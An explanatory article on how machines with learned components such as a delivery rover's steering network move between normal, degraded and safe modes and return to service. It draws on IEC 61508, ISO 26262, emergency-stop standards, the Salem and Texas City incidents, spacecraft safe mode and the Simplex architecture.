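# Recovering a machine-learning system from an abnormal operating mode: degraded modes, safe states and return to normal operation

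## What a safe state, a degraded mode and recovery are

Many machines now depend on a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules an engineer wrote. A neural network may detect pedestrians for a car, steer a warehouse robot or read a hospital scan. Sooner or later such a part behaves abnormally, and someone or something has to decide what the machine does next and when, if ever, the part regains control. Engineers call this recovery. Most of their terms for it predate machine learning and come from industrial plants, trains and aircraft.

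A small delivery rover carries parcels along pavements at walking pace, and a neural network sets its steering and speed from camera images. Its makers have approved it for dry pavements in daylight, which are its *operating domain*. Late one afternoon, the low sun casts a hard shadow across the pavement, and the network steers towards a bollard. The camera and computer work and the program runs as written, but the network is in an *abnormal mode*, a period in which a component's behaviour or operating conditions fall outside what people approved.

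A *monitor*, a separate part that runs alongside the network, checks the network's output, here against a simple distance sensor. When the planned path crosses the bollard, the monitor switches control to a *fallback controller*, a much simpler program that engineers have verified to be safe and that can do little except brake and swerve. The fallback controller can stop the rover in time if the bollard is well ahead, but not if it is a hand's breadth away. The *recoverable region* is the set of positions, speeds and headings from which the controller can still keep the rover safe, and the monitor has to act before the rover leaves that region.

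Suppose the rover stops beside the bollard, on a wide pavement. This is a *safe state* if the risk of harm in that place is acceptably low for a stated length of time. If the monitor had picked up the glare earlier, the rover could have continued more slowly and kept further away from objects. That would have been a *degraded mode*, which means continued operation with a stated, smaller set of functions or conditions. If a motor had overheated, a protective circuit would have cut the power at once. Engineers call such an automatic shutdown a *trip*. They often add a *latch*, which holds the machine in its safe state until somebody deliberately resets it, even if the motor has already cooled.

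The *return condition* is the test that the system must pass before the network steers again. Designers usually make it stricter than the condition for leaving normal operation, so that a rover near the threshold does not switch back and forth between its two controllers. This is called *hysteresis*. If designers decide that the network itself has to change, they can restore an earlier version that worked (a *rollback*) or train a new one, which then needs a fresh round of testing (*revalidation*) before it steers the rover on the pavement.

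### Three meanings of recovery

When an operator reports that the rover has recovered, the operator may mean that the machine is in a safe condition again, that deliveries have resumed, or that the network can be trusted again. Each of these can be true without the others. A rover stopped beside the bollard is safe, but the parcel is late and the network would make the same mistake tomorrow. If a person then drives the rover to the customer by remote control, service resumes but the network is no better. Service can also resume without safety if somebody clears the alarm and the same network takes over under the same low sun. Or the makers may retrain the network overnight and find that it passes its tests while the rover is still lying on its side in a cycle lane, neither safe nor in service.

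Researchers who study robots and monitors distinguish these meanings, though not always by these names. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) surveys methods for catching errors in networks that interpret sensor data. It distinguishes the immediate reaction to an alarm from the practice of storing the images that caused it and retraining on them later. According to the survey, retraining reduces dangerous errors in the long run but does not guarantee the system's safety now. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) points out that a failed attempt may leave a robot unable to continue its original plan, so that it needs recovery, a safe way to end the task, or help. Repairing the model is a separate process with its own stages. New weights, the numbers that training adjusts, need validation before release, and releasing them does not yet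 put them in control of any robot.

Each meaning also requires its own evidence. A speed reading and a distance sensor can show that the rover is standing still with nothing near it, and a delivery log can show that parcels are arriving, but none of these shows whether the network will steer correctly past the next shadow.

### How the standards define a safe state

Most of the formal language comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. The definitions volume of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC is the equipment under control, such as a press, reactor or rover, as distinct from the electronics that control it. In a note, IEC adds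 that the equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. A hovering drone, for example, stays in a safe state only while its controller is running.

That definition depends on the meaning of safety, which IEC 61508 defines as freedom from unacceptable risk. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objected that the standard does not specify who accepts the risk. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads when he wrote, but Germans continued to drive, which implies that they accepted the risk and that the roads were safe under this definition. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, treats safety as a matter of degree, with a tolerable level of risk that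 changes with the context. For example, the limit for an airliner differs from the limit for the same aircraft in military service. Checking whether a state is safe therefore requires a stated situation and a stated risk limit.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares the definitions in the vehicle standards. ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". Its examples of operating modes are "system off", "system active" and "degraded operation". Together, these entries allow degraded operation itself to be a safe state, so the machine need not stop. The note in IEC 61508 on intermediate and continuously controlled states supports much the same conclusion.

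Stolte and colleagues find the ISO wording inconclusive and drop the phrase about failure. They define a safe state as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines a failure as the result of a fault, but the rover headed for the bollard without any fault in the usual sense. The shorter definition covers that case as well.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

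These three terms describe what a system does after a fault. Automotive papers used them loosely, and some counted a system with reduced performance as fail-operational. Stolte and colleagues replaced this loose usage with an explicit test. For a given combination of faults *f*, which may be a single failed sensor or several defects at once, *o(f)* is 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it stays in a safe state without providing that function, and −1 otherwise. If the system still provides the function, the test compares the performance still available, *p*ₐ(*f*), with the nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ expected of a fault-free system.

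| Term | Condition | The rover after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | One of two cameras dies, the other suffices, and deliveries go on as before |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙₒₘ | The remaining camera has a narrower view, so the rover delivers more slowly |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | Both cameras die, and the rover stops at the edge of the pavement and stays there |
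| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | Both cameras die, and the rover rolls on |

Each label applies to a system only with respect to a particular combination of faults. A rover may be fail-operational if its camera fails but fail-unsafe if its brakes fail. To call the rover fail-safe without qualification, its makers would have to know every combination of faults that can occur, which the paper calls "challenging to say the least".

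IEC 61508 avoids the concept of fail-safe for a related reason. The first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), acknowledged that the concept may have value where failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low, but left it out because the standard had to cover much more complex systems. The 2010 edition does not explicitly use the concept either, though it accepts designs that do if they meet its other requirements. The same reasoning applies to large neural networks, whose failure modes are very poorly defined.

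### Why a safe state belongs to the whole system

A part can be in a safe state while the machine around it is unsafe. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car that steers purely by electronics, with two motors on one steering rack. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism stops it from applying torque. Motor A on its own has failed safely, but whether the car is safe depends on motor B. If motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If it cannot supply even that, the car is unsafe.

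Conversely, a system can fail safely even when one of its components has become unsafe, which is the arrangement most designers want for a neural network. In a second example from the same paper, the normal driving software of an automated vehicle plans an emergency path, with a speed limit along it, in addition to its ordinary route. The emergency path ends in what vehicle standards call a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. If the driving software later fails so badly that it can no longer keep the vehicle safe, a separate unit named Safe Halt follows the emergency path, using its own obstacle detection to avoid collisions. The driving software then scores −1 (unsafe), and the vehicle as a whole scores 0 (failed safely).

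Whether a state is safe also depends on the situation outside the machine. Other road users may have to adapt to a vehicle that pulls over, so the safety of its stopping place depends partly on them. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that they presume, and do not prove, that the end of the emergency path is a safe state. The rover's network is switched off in the same way beside a bollard and on a level crossing, but a rover stopped on the crossing could be hit by a train.

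### The sequence of modes

A full cycle runs from normal operation to a degraded mode, the fallback controller, a safe state, a set of checks, and back to normal operation. Few incidents go through every stage. If a child runs out in front of the rover, it switches straight from normal operation to the fallback controller, and when a cloud covers the sun, it may go from the degraded mode straight back to normal operation. But the designers have to specify what triggers each transition, how long it may take, and who or what has the authority to order it.

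| Transition | Trigger | Time allowed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to degraded | Conditions approach the edge of the operating domain, or the network's uncertainty grows | Enough to slow down before the next hazard | The rover's own software |
| Degraded or normal to fallback | The rover is about to leave the recoverable region | Less than the time left in which braking still helps | The monitor, without asking anyone |
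| Fallback to safe state | The rover has avoided the hazard but cannot continue its trip | Less than the time for which the fallback controller can keep going | The fallback controller, perhaps with an operator who picks the place |
| Safe state to checks | The rover is at rest and its surroundings are calm | No longer than the stopped rover stays safe where it is | A person or the software, depending on the design |
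| Checks to normal | The return condition holds | A minimum period for which the condition must keep holding | The point on which the competing views differ most |

There is little doubt that the system itself must make the early transitions, because a warning to a human takes seconds to have any effect. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control back to a driver can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction. The time allowed for a transition must also include the monitor's delay, because a correct alarm is useless if it arrives after the rover has left the recoverable region.

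Moving into a degraded mode can give the system better information as well as reduce the danger. The National Academies describe a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer so that the camera gets a better view, and at night it might turn up its headlights. If the object still looks unfamiliar and capable of moving, the car should give it a very wide margin.

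Once the machine has stopped somewhere safe, there may be minutes or hours for a person to inspect it, for software to run tests, or for engineers to change the model.

### What is different about a learned component

Conventional equipment fails because hardware breaks down or because someone made a mistake in the design. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) calls the second kind a systematic failure, a term it takes from IEC 61508. Such a failure follows deterministically from its cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Engineers know a good deal about avoiding systematic failures in ordinary software because they can check the program against a written specification.

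A learned component has no written specification. Its training data in effect serves as one, and no data set covers every situation. The component can go wrong without a wire breaking or a program crashing, and the National Academies list several ways this happens. Training data may leave out parts of the operating domain, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. People may have mislabelled images. A network may also learn an accidental regularity, like the one that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background.

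This case is a problem for the scheme of fault combinations. Stolte and colleagues assume that a fault-free system can always maintain a safe state, and they limit their definitions to systems with a sufficient specification, whose technical limitations engineers have fully considered. Under the low sun, the rover had no fault that anyone could have listed, so the scheme would have classed it as operating normally while it drove at the bollard. The scheme still works if the missing shadows in the training data count as a design fault, but then nobody can list all the possible faults beforehand. A separate vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities. Stolte and colleagues leave extending their taxonomy to that field for later work.

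General functional safety standards are only now beginning to cover AI. In 2024 ISO/IEC observed that mature functional safety standards did not address AI and that some prohibited it. BSI, the British standards body, has posted the draft scope of the next edition of IEC 61508. The draft covers one class of AI algorithms outright and another only together with additional requirements from a companion document. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the new edition's expected publication date.

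A learned component may also give no sign that it is failing. A severed cable produces no reading and a crashed program stops responding, but a network given an input unlike its training data still returns an answer in the usual form, often with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network that labels street scenes and has no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network labels the dog's pixels as something else. Networks can be wrong on familiar inputs too. In the survey's figures, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of test photographs, got about one picture in eleven wrong.

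The system therefore needs a monitor, but monitors have weaknesses that depend on what they examine. One that inspects the incoming images is good at detecting broken sensors and bad weather but poor at detecting new kinds of object. One that reads the network's confidence scores needs hardly any computation and is good at flagging unusual inputs, but it appears to be worse at detecting actual errors. The two tasks differ because the network may process an unusual image correctly and still make errors on ordinary ones. Comparison with a laser scanner works well for checking geometry but hardly at all for telling one category of object from another. A reliable estimate of the network's uncertainty would in theory be enough, but according to Ferreira and colleagues, the available methods are either too slow or not dependable enough for safety-critical use. They also report that several published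 monitors did poorly in a later comparison, despite good results in the original papers.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Researchers often set a monitor's threshold so that 95 per cent of valid images pass, and then measure how many invalid ones it catches. If the rover's camera takes ten images a second, a monitor with that setting would reject a valid image every two seconds on average. If the network errs on one image in a thousand and the monitor catches 95 per cent of those errors, there would still be more than fifty false alarms for every true one. Real images come in correlated runs and few designers would act on a single alarm, so these figures overstate the disruption. Even so, a more tolerant threshold spares the rover needless stops but lets more of the network's errors through.

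More testing before release does not remove the difficulty. The National Academies recommend a detector for the edge of the operating domain and a novelty detector for every learned component, but explain that neither will be perfect. A domain detector that uses a camera to check for fog is itself a learned component and makes its own errors. A novelty detector compares an object with what the network already represents, but networks learn to represent only the features that their training task required, so an object that is new in some other respect looks familiar. Engineers can estimate such a detector's error rate from known novelties, but the estimate holds only if future novelties resemble those, and nobody can test that assumption before deployment. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

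The lack of alarms from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that the network has recovered, just as it was weak evidence a minute before the incident that the network was healthy. People who accept this still disagree about what should happen next. One view is that a stopped system should wait until a person has examined the situation and released it. Another is that control should return to the learned component automatically once measurable conditions hold. A third is that the system should keep working with reduced capability wherever it can, instead of stopping. A fourth is that the component must not return until someone has restarted it, or has rolled it back or corrected it and tested the result.

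The right choice among these for a given machine depends on three questions. Is the fault still there after a restart? Is the stopped system safe where it stands, for as long as it has to stay there? What evidence should allow the component to return to operation, and who decides whether that evidence is good enough?

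## The view that a stopped system should wait for a person to release it

Engineers who favour latches object to the simplest alternative, letting a machine resume as soon as the trigger clears, because stopping often clears the trigger without fixing its cause. An overheated motor cools once it has no power, even if its fan is still blocked. A rover standing beside a bollard no longer plans a path through it, but its network still misreads hard shadows. If the machine restarted at that point, it might well trip again, perhaps in a worse place.

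Restarting can also be dangerous. Somebody may reach into a stopped press to free a jam, and returning power can set parts moving unexpectedly. If the stopped machine really is safe, a needless delay usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. But a latch only adds delay unless the person who releases the machine finds out something that its sensors cannot detect.

### Emergency stops and the separate start command

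Factory machines have the most explicit version of the rule. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, both separate the reset from the start. In the second edition of the emergency stop standard, ISO (2006) made manual reset compulsory and also required mechanical latching, so that a pressed button physically stays in. A stop and restart now go as follows:

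1. Somebody presses the button. The machine either loses power at once (a category 0 stop) or brakes under power and loses it after coming to rest (category 1). The stop command then persists until a person resets it.
2. Somebody inspects the machine to find out why the button was pressed. IDEC, a manufacturer of switches, quotes the clause that obliges the machine's instructions to demand this inspection before anyone releases the button.
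3. A person releases the button by hand. According to Pilz, which makes safety controls, this has to happen at the button that gave the command, not from a central control room, and only after the hazard has gone.
4. The machine stays still. As iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises the rule, the reset only allows restarting, and somebody must then give a separate start command.

If releasing an emergency stop button also started the machine, a worker who released it without looking could set the machine moving while a colleague's arm was inside. Resetting at the button puts the worker near the part of the plant where someone saw trouble. Safety software can also separate resetting from starting. The manual for PLCnext controllers describes a restart inhibit and warns that a machine may need an additional start command after the reset, depending on the designer's risk analysis.

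*Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), published by the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, goes further for faults in the safety equipment itself, requiring a repair as well as a person's decision. If a dangerous failure has shut a machine down, designers must prevent an automatic restart until someone has fixed the fault.

The weak point is that someone can release the button without looking inside the machine, and IDEC points out that the standard does not require protection against unintended resets. Where several people work in a danger zone, the company suggests that each put a personal padlock on the pressed button so that nobody can release it while someone is still inside. Designers used to fit key-operated resets for this purpose, but the current standard advises against them because a key left in the button can injure the hand of anyone who strikes it in an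 emergency.

People may also start resetting a stopped system out of habit. Packaging Strategies' *Machinery* recommends that workers press an emergency stop only twice a year, to test it, unless there is an emergency. The article adds that some manufacturers have their operators use it for routine shutdowns. An operator who releases the button at the start of every shift has little reason to treat a pressed button as a warning.

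ZVEI observes that unwanted downtime also gives people an incentive to tamper with protective equipment, especially when every detected fault causes an immediate stop. A worker who bypasses a light curtain to keep a line running removes the protection along with the latch. Defenders of latching can answer that the remedy is fewer false stops and better-designed resets. That answer is good for a press that seldom stops, but weaker where a single stop halts a chain of connected factories, which is the case that concerns ZVEI.

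### Process plants and the hazards of starting up

A chemical plant takes far longer to restart than a press, but IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, still requires the plant's automatic protection to latch unless the designers have specified otherwise. Even after a reset, the control system accepts a start command only if it meets certain conditions, called start-up *permissives*. For a gas-fired furnace, these typically include closed fuel valves and a fan that has been running long enough to flush out unburnt gas. The permissives cover only what instruments can measure, so the operator still has to judge whether the cause of the shutdown is understood.

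Some protective functions would prevent equipment from starting. A low-flow trip, for example, would stop a pump before it had moved any liquid. Operators therefore have to bypass such a trip temporarily, and IEC 61511 calls for written controls, a maximum duration and other measures to compensate for the lost protection. Many plants use a timer that restores the protection even if the operator forgets.

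In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a *pre-startup safety review* before hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified plant. The company must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that procedures are ready, that it has reviewed the hazards or the changes, and that the operators are trained. An unmodified plant that has tripped does not need this review and restarts under written operating procedures, which must cover start-up after an emergency shutdown. A rover with a retrained network resembles the modified plant, while one that resumes with the same network resembles the plant that tripped.

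Starting up can be dangerous. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). After a month of maintenance, operators were restarting a unit that makes higher-octane components for petrol. They overfilled and overheated a distillation tower, its pressure relief system opened, and liquid hydrocarbons overflowed from a vent stack. A running vehicle engine probably ignited the vapour. The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Findings on Fatal Explosion at Texas Refinery* (2006) describes the start-up as an infrequent operation and notes that all the deaths occurred in temporary trailers, which stood too close to the unit.

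Human Factors 101's *BP Texas City* reports that the industry regards start-up as significantly more hazardous than normal running, and mentions a 1998 refinery accident in Anacortes, Washington, as another example. It does not give a figure for the difference. Two accidents are not enough to calculate a sound one, which would also require the hours that plants spend starting up. There is still clear reason for concern, because levels, temperatures and pressures are all changing during start-up, some protection may be bypassed, and the crew may not have started the unit for months.

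The Texas City accident is better evidence for caution about restarting than for relying on people, because people were running that start-up. It also gives designers a reason to avoid needless trips, since every trip leads to another start-up.

### Two failures at Salem

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, a person's permission to restart gave little protection because nobody had read the relevant record carefully enough. When sensors detect a dangerous condition, the protection system signals two circuit breakers. If either opens, control rods drop into the reactor core and stop the chain reaction. In 1983 the automatic signal operated only one mechanism on each breaker, a spring-and-latch device called the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch also operated a second, the shunt trip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats a failure to shut down as one of the most serious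 events at a plant because it could rupture the cooling system and end in a core melt.

On 22 February 1983, the loss of an electrical supply at Salem Unit 1 set off many alarms. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant before a supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator at the switch accidentally pulled off its handle, put it back and shut the reactor down. Conditions had reached the automatic trip point at almost the same moment. Because the manual trip had worked, nobody noticed that both breakers had failed to respond to the automatic signal. The company reviewed every trip but had no formal procedure for the reviews, and the reactor went back into operation.

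On 25 February the protection system signalled a trip again, and both breakers failed again. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, but it took them about half an hour to realise that the automatic protection had failed. NRC inspectors arrived the next day and began asking questions. The staff only then re-examined the computer's printout for 22 February and discovered the first failure.

The printout had been available for four days. Salem shows that reviewers have to check whether the protection worked, even when the shutdown succeeded. It does not show that people make better reviewers than software, because a program that compared the time of the trip signal with the time the breakers opened could probably have caught the failure at once.

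The breakers also showed that a successful operation after a fault proves little. One breaker on Unit 2 had failed in August 1982 and one in January 1983. After the January failure, technicians cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 as well. Both of Unit 1's breakers opened properly on 20 February, but neither did two days later. After the second failure, technicians lubricated all but one of the failed devices and could no longer reproduce the fault. The NRC found several likely contributors, including wear, dirt and poor lubrication, and thought their effects had added up. An NRC consultant advised that a single failure during testing should rule out an attachment "no matter how many successful operations follow", and NRC staff agreed.

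### The review before restart

Before Unit 1 could restart, the NRC required the company to adopt a formal *post-trip review* by two licensed shift supervisors. They collected the computer's sequence of events, the alarm printouts and the control room's recorder charts, and they interviewed the people who had been on shift. They also recorded the plant's state before the event, any work in progress that could have contributed, and any equipment already out of service. They had to note alarms that were unusual for such an event and expected alarms that had not sounded.

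From this material they had to establish what had caused the trip and whether the equipment had worked as designed. The answers determined who could authorise the restart:

| Finding of the review | Further work before restart | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is clear and all equipment worked as designed | The operations manager goes over the completed review | The operations manager |
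| The cause is unclear, or there is doubt about any equipment | An investigation, which the station's review committee examines | The general manager, after hearing from the committee |

NRC staff asked why the general manager should not authorise every restart. The company replied that the general manager or a deputy would hear about each event and could overrule the operations manager. The staff also worried that the shift supervisors could not reliably interpret the timing of entries on the printout. The company agreed that, until it had improved the format and the training, a supervisor who specialised in instruments would read every printout before a restart.

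In July 1983, NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, to every holder of a US reactor operating licence or construction permit. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. Operators needed procedures and data recording good enough to ensure that the causes of an unscheduled shutdown, and the response of safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". They had 120 days to report under oath how far they already complied. In pressurised-water reactors with trip breakers, the automatic signal would have to operate the shunt trip as well as the undervoltage attachment, so that a stuck attachment could no longer block the trip.

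NRC did not quite meet the demanding standard of "fully understood" at Salem. Its March report called wear the most probable cause, left some questions to a longer programme, and accepted operation with new attachments. The manufacturer had tripped each new attachment 25 times, and the company tripped it ten more times after installation. If the trials were independent, 35 successes in a row would still be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of about 8 per cent, so the tests alone could not establish that the breakers were reliable. NRC's confidence also rested on new parts, a physical explanation that fitted the old parts, and a programme of regular maintenance and testing.

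### Spacecraft that wait for a command

Interplanetary spacecraft are designed with a waiting state called *safe mode*. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) describes it as a state in which the craft switches off non-essential equipment and holds an orientation that keeps it powered, at a tolerable temperature and able to receive commands. Controllers on Earth diagnose the problem and then return the craft to normal operation. While it waits, the craft needs continuous control to stay safe, as a hovering drone does.

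Imken and colleagues had compiled a database in 2018 of 240 such events on 21 spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which launched in 1989. Pujari and colleagues fitted distributions to these data, with means of 245 days between events and about 56 hours for a recovery. These averages imply that a typical craft spends roughly 1 per cent of its time recovering. About 70 per cent of recoveries end within three days, but one version of the model puts about 5 per cent in a separate cluster at around nine days. The analysis leaves out cascades, in which one safe mode leads to another, and some of the recorded recovery times depend on people's judgement.

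Mission planners care more about bad luck than about averages. Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed six-year Mars mission a million times and found that the outage 99.7 per cent of missions would not exceed was between 82 and 85 days, or just under 4 per cent of the mission. They assumed that radio contact would occur every three days and that restoring normal operation would take 12 hours, so part of the outage would come from waiting for the next contact. They suggest that more frequent contact would shorten the outage, and that a craft that could diagnose itself better and send controllers more useful data might do so too. With either change, people would still decide when to return the craft to normal operation.

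Waiting in a safe state can still cause losses. On 4 April 2025, NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode twice during a close pass of Jupiter, the first time about an hour before its closest approach. SatNews reported that its science instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, so it missed the observations it would have made then, including those at closest approach. Spacecraft with electric engines have a different problem, because they may need to thrust for weeks at a time. *One Neural Operator for Re-planning Low-Thrust Cislunar Transfers after Thrust Outages* (2026) explains that such a craft has to make up for the interruption with whatever time and fuel remain.

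Controllers do not always remove the cause before they release a craft, and sometimes they cannot. The computer on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted unexpectedly in February 2009. Engineers concluded that a cosmic ray or solar particle had most likely hit the electronics and produced a false voltage reading. *Mars orbiter enters safe mode after disturbance* (2009) reports that the orbiter was in safe mode again in June after a similar reboot. Controllers cannot stop such particles, so a second event of this kind does not show that the first release was a mistake. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) lists "unknown" among the database's categories of cause, which suggests that controllers have also resumed missions without an explanation.

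### Releasing a component that nobody can fully explain

Spacecraft can wait for a person partly because they rarely enter safe mode. A mission that enters it every eight months can assemble a team each time. If a company ran a thousand delivery rovers, each of which stopped once a day until a person released it, and a proper inspection took ten minutes, the company would need about 167 hours of inspection a day, or about twenty people working full shifts.

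Those operators would also learn that most alarms are false. The monitor in the earlier example raised more than fifty false alarms for every true one, so an operator who released every rover without checking would be right about 98 per cent of the time. After a few weeks, most operators would stop checking carefully, and the latch would then delay the rovers without protecting anyone. Early versions of Simplex, a design that pairs a complex controller with a simple verified one, relied on a person to re-enable the complex controller. This practice is easier to sustain for one experimental machine than for a fleet.

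Supporters of latching reply that designers can reserve the latch for serious events, such as those in which the fallback controller had to brake hard, and not use it for brief uncertainty. Designers can also require the operator to answer a specific question about the scene before the release button works, or give release authority to someone whose pay does not depend on deliveries. A regulator has held that authority for some robotaxi fleets. These measures reduce careless releases, but they do not give the operator any more insight into the network.

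Salem's procedure helps here because it examined the cause of the trip separately from the performance of the protection. The rover's makers may never learn exactly why the network steered at the bollard, but they can nearly always find out when the monitor raised the alarm, how far away the bollard was, and whether the fallback controller had enough room to stop. If the alarm came late and the rover missed the bollard only because a wheel slipped, the next incident could end in a collision, whatever caused the steering error. A review of the logs would reveal the late alarm and the slip, provided the rover records accurate times for each event.

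The question of cause is much harder to carry over. Salem's rule sent unexplained events to the general manager, and for a neural network that could mean nearly every event. Taken literally, NRC's phrase "fully understood" would keep many rovers parked permanently. A more realistic standard is to identify the circumstances of the failure. If the operator sees a hard shadow in the recorded images, the company can keep its rovers off west-facing pavements late in the afternoon. But the bollard's colour may have caused the error instead. Engineers can test this by running the network on copies of the images, with the shadow removed in some and the bollard recoloured in others.

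The company also cannot fix the problem by installing a new part, as NRC accepted at Salem. Replacing the attachment there removed the wear, but a fresh copy of the same network has the same weights and will make the same errors on the same images.

A remote operator has a clear advantage over the monitor because most people can tell a shadow from a kerb at a glance. The operator can therefore judge with some confidence whether it is safe to drive the rover past the bollard by hand, and that judgement justifies releasing the wheels. It is much weaker grounds for returning control to the network at the next corner, because seeing the pavement does not tell the operator how the network will interpret it.

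## The view that control should return automatically once conditions are met

Engineers who favour automatic return build the system so that nobody has to predict how the network will steer next. The monitor and the fallback controller keep running after the network regains control. If the network repeats its mistake, the monitor switches back to the fallback controller, and no harm follows as long as the rover is still far enough from danger. A computer can check this from distances and speeds alone, ten times a second on every rover in a fleet.

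Supporters of automatic return accept that the network can pass this check without having recovered. A network that sometimes makes mistakes can still be the best driver available most of the time, and keeping it switched off after every brief lapse wastes its abilities without making the rover much safer.

### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs are versions of Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A *decision module*, which does the monitor's job, checks at every step whether the complex controller, now often a neural network, is about to take the machine out of the recoverable region. If so, the module switches to the fallback controller. Engineers have to verify the fallback controller and the decision module, but not the complex controller.

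Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trace the Simplex design to engineers who wanted to test new controllers and upgrade control software on machines where a failure could do harm. Manual re-enabling suited that setting because a person could decide when to retry a failed upgrade. If a network fails briefly but often, the system needs a rule for returning control to it as well as a rule for taking control away.

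### The leaving condition and the return condition

Phan, Grosu and colleagues define both rules formally in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Let *s* be the machine's state, *a* the action the network proposes, *f*(*s*, *a*) the state one time step later, and *β*(*s*) the action the fallback controller would take in state *s*. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of safe states that the machine never leaves under the fallback controller, so if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is in *R* too.

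The *leaving condition* *L*(*s*, *a*) has to be true whenever *f*(*s*, *a*) lies outside *R*. It may be true in other cases as well, since an unnecessary switch costs only performance. With *C*(*s*) as the return condition, the decision module applies these rules at every step:

- If the network was in control and *L*(*s*, *a*) is true, the fallback controller takes over.
- If the fallback controller was in control and *C*(*s*) is true, the network takes over.
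- Otherwise nothing changes.

These rules are safe only if *C*(*s*) implies that *L*(*s*, *a*) is false. At the step when control returns, the decision module checks only *C*, because the fallback controller was in control until then, and the network's action goes straight to the wheels. If *L* were also true, that action could take the rover out of the recoverable region, and the fallback controller would take over one step later in a state from which it can no longer guarantee safety. As long as the implication holds, the choice of return condition does not affect safety, because the leaving condition protects the rover at every later step. It affects only how often control switches and how long the network drives.

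One of the two return tests that Phan and colleagues propose simulates the network driving the machine for the next *T* steps and returns control to it if the leaving condition stays false throughout. This rules out trouble only for the actions the network takes in the simulation, not for every possible action, but that is enough if the real network behaves the same way.

The other test returns control when the current state is far enough from every state in which the network would trigger the leaving condition. Writing *π*(*s*′) for the network's action in state *s*′ and *d* for distance, the test is

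inf { *d*(*s*, *s*′) : *L*(*s*′, *π*(*s*′)) is true } > *ε*

where *ε* is the required margin. The infimum is the distance to the nearest such state. The published formula has a supremum instead, which would be the distance to the farthest one. This must be a slip, because a rover five centimetres from one bollard and five metres from another would then pass easily. The paper's own explanation, and its worked example, use the nearest.

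### The thresholds for a small rover

That example is a disc-shaped rover with a radius of 10 cm and 32 distance sensors around its edge. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s, and it can brake at 1.6 m/s². The fallback controller must be able to stop it at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and the designers allow another 0.01 m for objects that protrude between two sensors.

Braking from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2 × 1.6), which is 0.2 m at top speed. The decision module simulates one step of 0.1 s with the network's proposed action and takes control away if the shortest sensor reading would then be less than

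0.2 + *v*²/3.2 + 0.01 metres.

This threshold is 0.41 m at full speed, 0.26 m at half speed and 0.21 m when the rover is standing still.

The return condition is based on the worst case, in which the network drives the rover toward the nearest obstacle at top speed for five steps, covering 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.4 m. The rover must still have room to brake after that, so control returns only when the shortest reading is at least 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 m, whatever the rover's speed at that moment.

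The hysteresis is the 0.4 m gap between the two full-speed thresholds. Suppose that control returns at exactly 0.81 m and the network drives straight at the obstacle. The predicted readings at successive steps are 0.73, 0.65, 0.57, 0.49 and 0.41 m. None is below the lower threshold, so the network keeps control for at least half a second.

Without the gap, control could return as soon as the leaving condition was false. A rover that had braked to a standstill 0.25 m from a bollard would qualify, since its threshold would have dropped to 0.21 m. If the network then accelerated towards the bollard, the decision module would have to take control away again at the next step. The rover would be safe, but it would keep starting and stopping in front of the bollard without making progress.

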